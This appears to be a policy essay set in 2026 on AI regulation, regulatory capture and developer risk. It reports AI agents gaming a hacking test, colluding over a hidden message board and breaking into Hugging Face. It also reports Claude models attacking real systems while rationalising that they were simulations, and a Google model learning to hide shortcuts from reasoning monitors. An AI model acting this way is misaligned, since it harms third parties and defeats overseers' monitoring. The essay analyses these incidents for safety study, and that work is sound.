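| Evaluators | Government develops standards, explores licensing and could assign evaluators at random | Evaluators certify themselves |
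| Blocking a model | Several options, one of which is to go through a court | Commerce must win in court |
| Updating the rules | An agency reviews who is covered every year and may write further rules | Commerce cannot set safety standards |

Some of what Anthropic was criticized for is consistent with its earlier positions. It had listed court enforcement as an option in June, and had recommended California's definition of catastrophic risk. The change on evaluators is harder to excuse, because the company had warned in June that developers would shop around for the most lenient one. Amodei's essay that month was stricter in tone than either document. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted the government to "block or reverse" the release of any that failed high safety standards.

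Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded for the company in a statement included in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the preemption language so that states could keep a role in areas such as evaluator standards and a developer's ability to shut a model down. He noted that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not also limit regulation. He also argued that the power to block models was substantial enough to need protection against abuse.

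Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse after the Pentagon dispute. Mowshowitz also takes the danger seriously, and says the government's ad hoc action against Anthropic's Fable 5 model did lasting damage. But he thinks a government facing a possibly irreversible catastrophe must be able to take a model down before arguing in court. That seems right for emergencies, and the June framework had already suggested doing this through temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

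On November 30 Amodei moved much further than Cimino had. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. These positions are incompatible with the October draft, so either Amodei changed his mind within six weeks or his lobbyists had been offering a compromise that he would not defend in public. Either way, outsiders learned what Anthropic would accept only because somebody leaked the draft.

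### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that hurt startups. Regulation does sometimes favor big companies. They can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more sales, so they may welcome rules that would put a smaller competitor out of business.

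Suppose, with invented figures, that complying with a safety law costs $20 million a year. That is 0.03 percent of revenue for a company with $60 billion in sales and 40 percent for a startup with $50 million. If the law covers only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, the startup pays nothing, and no covered company pays more than 4 percent of revenue.

Most of the rules that Anthropic supports have such thresholds. Its June framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Those criteria include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but exclude nearly every startup. So Sacks's argument is weak against SB 53 and similar rules, because their direct costs fall mainly on the companies he accuses of wanting them.

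Thresholds don't remove every advantage that regulation can give established companies. A startup that relies on another developer's open-weight model would suffer if the rules made that developer stop releasing models, so Meta's objection to SB 1047 was not purely self-serving. A growing challenger will also cross the threshold eventually, and will have less money than the companies already above it.

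A more serious worry, which Olson attributes to both Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, is that a slowdown would preserve the leaders' lead. Testing and disclosure rules leave rivals free to catch up, but if every company works at half speed, a lead that would have lasted six months lasts a year. A fixed ceiling on capability would instead favor the followers, because it would stop the leader first and let the rest catch up. So would a waiting period that applied only to models more capable than any before. The kind of limit a leading company proposes is therefore evidence of its motives. Amodei's waiting period would hold back whichever company had the best model, so someone who only wanted to stay ahead would be unlikely to propose it.

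The same scrutiny should apply to those who want less regulation. Eliminating state laws without replacing them would save the biggest developers money but save startups very little, since those laws already exempt most startups. Companies and their investors who spend tens of millions of dollars to elect lawmakers who will do that are also shaping regulation to serve their own interests.

A rule can help an incumbent and still reduce risk. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this pattern with laws that banned Sunday liquor sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close. Voters needed to know whether the laws reduced drinking, and they could not tell that from the bootleggers' profits. In Amodei's analogy, certification makes it very hard to start an aircraft manufacturer,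 which suits Boeing, but it also makes flying safer. If an AI safety rule favors the leading companies, legislators can ask whether a version that favors them less would protect the public equally well. They could, for example, pay for smaller developers' evaluations from a fund that the largest developers finance.

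## Can a well-meaning company still cause a disaster?

A company could support strict laws, keep its promises and turn away profitable customers, and still cause a disaster because its staff did not know how to make an AI system safe. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Staff who do know what to do may still miss a warning because they are busy, or get so used to small failures that they stop seeing them as warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious failures in 2026, and their own accounts of them are unusually detailed.

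### The attack on Hugging Face

Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests how good the model is at hacking. It switches off some of the usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability, and runs the model in sandboxes, virtual computers with little or no access to the outside world. In July 2026 it gave one of these tests, ExploitGym, to tens of thousands of AI agents. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

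OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents meant to work alone began leaving messages for one another on an internal service, and then got onto the internet. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spend six days at its offices studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

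The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Many agents soon got the right answers illegitimately, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had done it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They were wrong about the scoring, so the attack did not improve their scores.

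Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the agents on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

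In his September essay, Amodei noted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he thought a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

### What OpenAI missed

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI first noticed a problem on July 19, when a security alert flagged unusual activity on its own systems, and it connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day. So for more than a week OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into another company.

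The company had already missed several chances to stop its agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not learn how significant this was. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were communicating through the internal service. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the service went down because the agents had overloaded it, and responders found that someone or something had taken control of it. They fixed the flaws they knew about and testing resumed on July 7, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

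OpenAI blames its training as well as its security. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents cheated in increasingly elaborate ways, and the training reinforced the cheating. OpenAI also blames the impossible tasks, the agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals, and gaps in its own safeguards. It had software that monitored models' written reasoning for misbehavior but was not running it on these tests.

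OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from the incident, so the monitor should recognize that attack. More reassuringly, in a later test, giving the model ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

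OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, the day after it made the connection. That is only modest evidence of honesty, because Hugging Face was already looking for the attacker and might have found out anyway. OpenAI's technical report is better evidence, because it revealed that staff let the test continue in June, which outsiders would probably never have learned otherwise. But OpenAI left the June alarm out of the 16-item timeline in its blog post, which many more people will read.

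The outside investigation did not cover the worst of the missed warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at July 7 to 13. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had led dozens of colleagues in demanding information. He objected to the narrow scope and to OpenAI's refusal to release its logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026)). OpenAI has been fairly honest about its incompetence, but the public has to rely on the company's own account of what its staff knew in May and June.

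### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude got into real computer systems, and in August it found a fourth, from January. The same outside contractor had built the exercises in all four cases. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

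In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it recognized that the accounts were real. That may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the episode.

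These incidents were milder than OpenAI's but still harmed real organizations. Each run involved a single agent that kept to its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it was doing.

Anthropic's first explanation was too favorable to its models. On July 30 it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had mistaken real targets for part of a simulation. In the letter to Congress that Calvin criticized, quoted by Mowshowitz, it called the incidents a consequence of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked back the letter, and in September it withdrew the July explanation.

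Experiments on the Mythos 5 incident undermined that explanation. Researchers restarted the model at various points and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to identify the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The company admitted relying too much on what the model said it believed.

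The correction is good evidence of honesty, because few outsiders could have run those experiments and the results made Anthropic's product look worse. Anthropic's letter to Congress is evidence against it, because the letter gave a gentler account than the ones Anthropic published on August 31 and in September, in which it blamed the models as well as the setup. Whoever wrote the letter may simply not have consulted the researchers, but the mistake still favored Anthropic and was made to people with the power to regulate it. In a letter to Amodei, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions, including how often its models had acted outside their containers in the past year.

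Anthropic's competence looks worse than its honesty. As Casar pointed out, Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, when the earliest of the first three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that its models might misbehave this badly. But Anthropic went on to scan 481 million transcripts for more incidents, which a company that did not care would hardly have done.

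The company had also been struggling to keep up with its own growth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by the spring it was creating training environments (the tasks on which models practice) faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. After the summer's incidents it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company had previously seen no immediate need for a pause.

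### Google's training error

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake Google made while training a model. Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too, so the model could avoid it by no longer mentioning the shortcuts. The mistake harmed nobody outside the company.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In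 a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought it was becoming better behaved. Developers increasingly rely on written reasoning to catch dangerous behavior, and accidentally training on that reasoning could ruin the method without anyone noticing. Anthropic found that it had made the same mistake as Google in some of its own training runs.

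Google deserves credit for measuring and publishing the effect. But the admission did the company little harm, because the run was small and no product depended on it. The example also supported Google's policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning.

### How danger becomes normal

The best-known study of how careful people come to accept danger is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through one of the joints.

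In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA managers had mostly followed safety rules, although she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to stay on schedule. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings since the second shuttle flight in 1981. Each time, they investigated, found an explanation and judged the risk acceptable, and the next safe flight seemed to prove them right. They came to expect damage that the design was never meant to allow. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

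The space shuttle's earlier successes were weak evidence that it was safe. Challenger's last launch was the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had a 4 percent chance of disaster (an invented figure), there would still have been about a 38 percent chance that the first 24 all went well.

Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic. It had already seen milder forms of the faults behind its incidents and described them in reports on its models. One model had found excuses for price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and another had searched for users' login details. Publishing such findings is honest, but describing a fault in a long report can make it feel dealt with. Anthropic's human reviewers also sometimes dismissed valid automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so models kept training in those environments.

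OpenAI's decision not to stop its test in June fits the pattern less well. Models that cheat are a familiar nuisance to AI researchers, which may be why the alarm did not seem urgent. But NASA's engineers had years to get used to damaged O-rings, while the events at OpenAI took about two months. News of the first signs at OpenAI also did not reach the right people. Vaughan found the same problem at NASA, where the organization's structure kept important information from those who needed it.

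Good intentions don't protect a company against any of this. They may even make it worse, if people who know their colleagues care about safety are less likely to question their judgment.

A better safeguard is to decide in advance which side has the burden of proof. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying because of the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and the company's managers overruled them. The engineers felt that they had to prove the launch was unsafe. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alarms instead puts the burden on those who want to proceed.

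### Is careful operation enough?

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei argues that AI companies can learn to reduce the odds of disaster, which he says are not fixed like those of a dice roll. He says the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. "With the right choices," he writes, "we can make them very small." He adds in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but doesn't say there what would persuade it.

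Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without argument. He agrees that carelessness makes the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he doubts that doing the same things more carefully will be enough for superintelligence, and considers even the standard Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". He also points out that Amodei has to hold this view, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's race to the top, though that doesn't make it false.

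The incidents give each of them some support. Most of the immediate causes were ordinary and fixable, such as an open internet connection, monitors that were not running and tasks with no solution. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the contractor's tests had been properly isolated. But it could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. One of its new monitors would also have missed that incident, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

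If the same argument can mislead both a model and its monitor, a strategy based on several layers of defense has a serious problem. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one dangerous action in 100. If they fail independently, only one dangerous action in a million gets past all three. But if the third misses everything the second misses, one in 10,000 gets through.

Companies also run so many agents that even rare failures add up. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, or about one in 23,500, involved a break-in. At that rate, 10 million similar runs would include more than 400 with a break-in.

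Future evidence could help to settle the dispute.

| What to look at | Evidence for Amodei's view | Evidence for Mowshowitz's view |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of new incidents | Staff had skipped a known precaution | Staff had followed every procedure |
| Monitors | They catch kinds of misbehavior that nobody tuned them for | More capable models keep getting past them |
| Misbehavior as models improve | It becomes rarer in real use | It becomes rarer only when models recognize a test |
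| Explanations | Researchers find the causes and correctly predict which fixes will work | Causes stay unclear, or fixes fail on stronger models |

The trend at Anthropic is encouraging but hard to interpret. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. But they might also mistake the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

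Mowshowitz is mainly worried about systems more capable than any that exist now, so a few years without a serious incident would not prove him wrong. Another accident would not disprove Amodei's view either, if it happened because someone had again forgotten to seal a sandbox. But Amodei's view is reassuring only if companies are careful enough to avoid such mistakes. In 2026, two companies whose leaders had warned about AI for years were not, even with much weaker systems than the ones they plan to build.

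## Are smaller or less-known developers more dangerous?

The danger from a model depends on what it can do, how well its developer safeguards it, who can use it, and whether the developer can undo the release if something goes wrong. So although defenders of the leading companies can answer the failures of 2026 by pointing to developers that do much less about safety, those developers are not necessarily dangerous.

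Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminals each want help with a cyberattack. A strong closed model could help all of them, but its safeguards stop 95. A weaker open-weight model can help only 20, but nothing stops them, so it enables four times as many attacks. If the strong model's safeguards stopped only 70, it would enable 30 attacks and be the more dangerous model.

For loss of control, a model's ability matters more. A system too weak to break out of a test environment can't do much harm that way, even if nobody is watching it.

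### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute compares companies' safety practices twice a year in its AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence from before June 3. The institute counted an A as 4 points and an F as 0, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the domains.

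| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
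| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Company size explains little of this ranking. Alibaba got a D- despite being one of China's biggest technology companies, and xAI isn't small or obscure either. Anthropic came first, though it is far smaller than Google or Meta.

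The leaders have the smallest advantage in existential safety, which covers preparations for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities. The best and worst scores there are 1.3 points apart, compared with more than 2 points in every other domain. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher mainly because they had done more research and supported outside researchers.

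Much of each grade depends on what the company chooses to publish. The institute assumes that official reports are true, and it can't assess practices that companies rarely disclose, such as their spending on protecting model weights. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey. A secretive company may therefore be more careful than its grade suggests. The reviewers disagreed about how to judge companies with no whistleblowing policy and no reported whistleblowers.

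The grades also depend on judgment, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. Several reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger AI safety measures, including Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, the group whose messages OpenAI subpoenaed. The institute itself campaigns on AI risk, and two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organized, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. A careful company could reasonably decline to do either.

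These biases probably don't explain the gap between Anthropic's and Mistral's grades, since Mistral has no published safety framework to grade. A bigger problem for this comparison is that the reviewers graded companies' practices without adjusting for how capable their models are. Z.ai scored higher than Mistral even though it makes some of the open-weight models that are best at hacking. The reviewers also finished collecting evidence before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic found its own break-ins, so neither company's grade reflects those incidents.

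### Grok and xAI

xAI's failing grade partly reflects harm that has already happened. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. She also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, or roughly 30 to 40 million for each member of the team.

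xAI's first response was to limit the image tool to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called "not a solution" (Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*). It was also no sacrifice, since it gave people who wanted such images a reason to subscribe. Later in January xAI said it had restricted sexualized images of real people. Reuters tested Grok in February and found that it still made them, even when the user warned that the person had not consented. A British member of parliament, Jess Asato, sued xAI in July over fake images of her, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026), which also recounts the Reuters test. Her lawyers say xAI had explicitly told Grok that there were no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes.

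Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to reach conclusions. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12 (Fortune, 2026), and the European Commission followed two weeks later. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the tool without adequate protections (Junet, 2026, *Grok, X et xAI épinglés au Canada pour des deepfakes sexualisés*). The European case was still open in early December.

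European law already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

xAI shows little sign of being more careful about larger dangers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and nothing in xAI's framework that would tie a dangerous test result to a release decision. Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his competitors, so his company is a good example of how little a leader's fears can affect what the staff do.

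None of this harm required a frontier model. Grok hurt so many people because xAI gave a huge audience an image editor with weak safeguards. But xAI runs Grok on its own servers, so it could have fixed the tool or switched it off at any time.

### Mistral and releases that nobody can undo

Mistral gives up that option when it publishes a model's weights. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 by posting a download link on X, and acknowledged that the model had no moderation mechanism. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them.

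Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalizes open models, and that businesses that use its models can "build in the specific safety controls their context requires". That is a fair answer for a bank, which wants such controls, but it doesn't address misuse by criminals, who can leave them out. They can also leave out Shieldstral, a small model that Mistral released in 2026 to screen text and images for other models.

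*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains the difference between closed and open-weight models. A closed developer can monitor requests, block some of them with classifiers, ban users, improve its safeguards when somebody gets around them, and withdraw the model. These measures depend on controlling access, so a developer that releases its weights loses them permanently once people have copies.

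Before releasing an open model, a developer can train it to refuse harmful requests. But anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, and this often removes the refusals. Sometimes no training is needed. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

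Closed models are vulnerable too. Another nonprofit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, or wordings that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can patch those, though an attacker may have used them first. A thief who stole a closed model's weights could also strip out its safeguards as easily as an open model's, so the companies' poor record of documenting their security matters.

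Mistral's F reflects careless practices more than a high level of danger today. The institute grades at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, so Mistral did not need a model near the frontier to qualify. When AISI chose the open-weight models most likely to be best at hacking, it picked two Chinese models and none of Mistral's. But if Mistral caught up and kept releasing weights without a safety framework, it could do lasting damage with one release.

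### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates. In May 2026, *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, put the average gap in overall capability at four months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, reported in July that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as a closed model released six months before it. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found a larger gap on private tests, whose questions developers can't see and train on.

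| Source | What it measured | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests of various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

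The private tests are probably more reliable, because a developer that trains on public questions can look more advanced than it is. All of these figures also understate how far open models trail the best existing systems, since closed developers often use a model internally for months before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

A gap of several months gives defenders some time to prepare, but not much. In August, Z.ai warned that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). In October, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

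Not every strong open model is this capable. In July, British and American government testers tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. TechInformed reported that it reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. The testers still concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses on its own once somebody directed it to do so and gave it initial access.

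### The case for openness

Mistral also argues that openness limits the power of its biggest competitors. It told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk, and that open models that anyone can examine are the check on it.

Something like this has already happened, though a government caused it. Within days of Anthropic's public release of Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Anyone who had built a business on the model lost access to it through no fault of their own. No company or government can remotely switch off an open model that somebody has already downloaded. According to AISI, open models also let users keep their data private and adapt them to their own work, and let outside researchers do safety studies that require the weights.

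Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that Delangue's claim is overstated, because attackers adapt much faster than defenders. The Next Web explains that hospitals cannot change their methods in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

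The argument about power is strong for ordinary models and weaker for the most dangerous ones. Publishing weights lets more people use a model, but training the next one is still very expensive, so the same few companies decide what to build. For a model that can't do catastrophic harm, the benefits of openness probably outweigh the loss of control. For one that could help somebody make a pathogen, the harm from a single release could outweigh the benefits of many others, because no one could take it back. A developer could publish most of its models and withhold the few that fail a test for dangerous abilities. It would have to test them first, however, and the reviewers gave Mistral an F for risk assessment.

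### Small companies that sell themselves on safety

Some small developers present themselves as safer than the leaders. Ilya Sutskever, whose memo accused Altman of lying, left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence that June. The company said its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that its business model would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 it had not released anything, but it had raised about $3 billion and investors valued it at $32 billion.

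A company with no product won't lose customers by taking longer to release one, but outsiders can't test its models or compare its promises with its releases. The Future of Life Institute would not normally grade such a company, because it mainly selects those that have deployed highly capable models. California's SB 53 does not require a safety framework from a company with no revenue. The federal rules that Anthropic proposed in June would close part of this gap by also covering companies that spend heavily on research.

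Going without revenue costs the founders much less when investors are paying the bills, so it is a weaker signal of their intentions than it seems. A company that wanted to hide its methods from competitors would also release nothing. Sutskever acknowledged a drawback of working out of sight in a November 2025 interview, when he said there was value in letting the public see powerful AI as it develops.

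The history of such companies is not very reassuring. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all started small with similar aims, and DeepMind's founders got Google to agree to an ethics board when they sold the company. All three ended up racing one another. This is a biased sample, because a safety-minded company that stayed small or gave up would not be among today's leaders. But it suggests that a small company's good intentions are a poor guide to what it will do once it has a model worth billions.

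### Who benefits from the comparison?

The leading companies have commercial reasons to warn about open models. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks that both could solve every time, and Claude cost about 45 times as much per task. A rule against open releases would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from that price competition. The Next Web notes that Anthropic used to object to open models mainly over the theft of its intellectual property and now mainly cites safety.

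OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on August 17 that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that he wrote this only weeks after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The awkward timing does not make him wrong. Mistral has as strong an interest in playing down the danger as OpenAI has in playing it up, so tests by government institutes that sell no models are better evidence than either company's statements. The tests support Brockman on the lack of lasting safeguards, but they also show that open models differ a great deal. Kimi K3 did not run its own code in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20 with their safeguards off.

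A leading company can also use the comparison to advertise. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers warned of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences on the largest risks are marginal. Anthropic ranked first in the institute's index, but with a grade of C+.

### Where the claim holds

Some smaller or less-known developers pose a greater risk of misuse. An open-weight model a few months behind the frontier can be more dangerous than the frontier model, because criminals can use most of the same abilities without being monitored. A closed developer with a large audience and hardly any safety staff can also do widespread harm, as xAI did. But many small developers make models too weak to add much to what criminals can already do, and some careless developers are large. The leading companies are also partly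 responsible, since they usually develop dangerous abilities first and show competitors that it can be done.

The leading companies currently pose a greater risk of loss of control than smaller or less-known developers. They have the most capable systems, run them in the largest numbers, and use them to build their successors. Their agents also caused the most serious known incidents of 2026. Incident counts are biased against them, because a company has to look for such behavior to find it. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, which a safety team of two or three people could hardly have done. The problem also isn't confined to the leaders. According to the index, an Alibaba system took actions without permission. But the government tests, which don't depend on what companies disclose, show the best closed models well ahead at the hacking skills a system would need to break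 out.

The leading companies are only several months ahead. If xAI or an open-weight developer reached their present level with its current safety practices, it would probably be more dangerous than they are now, because it would have similar systems and fewer people watching them. After an open release, nobody could monitor all the copies.

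## Are rival states more dangerous?

Several of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so an argument about careless developers easily turns into one about a rival state. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". People who argue this way usually make three claims: that Chinese developers are less careful, that the Chinese government would use powerful AI for repression or conquest, and that China is close enough to take the lead. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, and one can be true without the rest. A repressive government, for example, may have careful developers or be far from taking the lead.

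### How careful are Chinese developers?

By June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that the three companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and said that leaving extreme risks entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity". They praised Z.ai for having some means of responding to incidents, and Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about how its models misbehave. The institute did not grade Moonshot AI.

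Voluntary safety promises by Chinese AI companies have not helped much. According to the 2025 AI Frontiers article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and DeepSeek did not take part in a second round of voluntary commitments within China.

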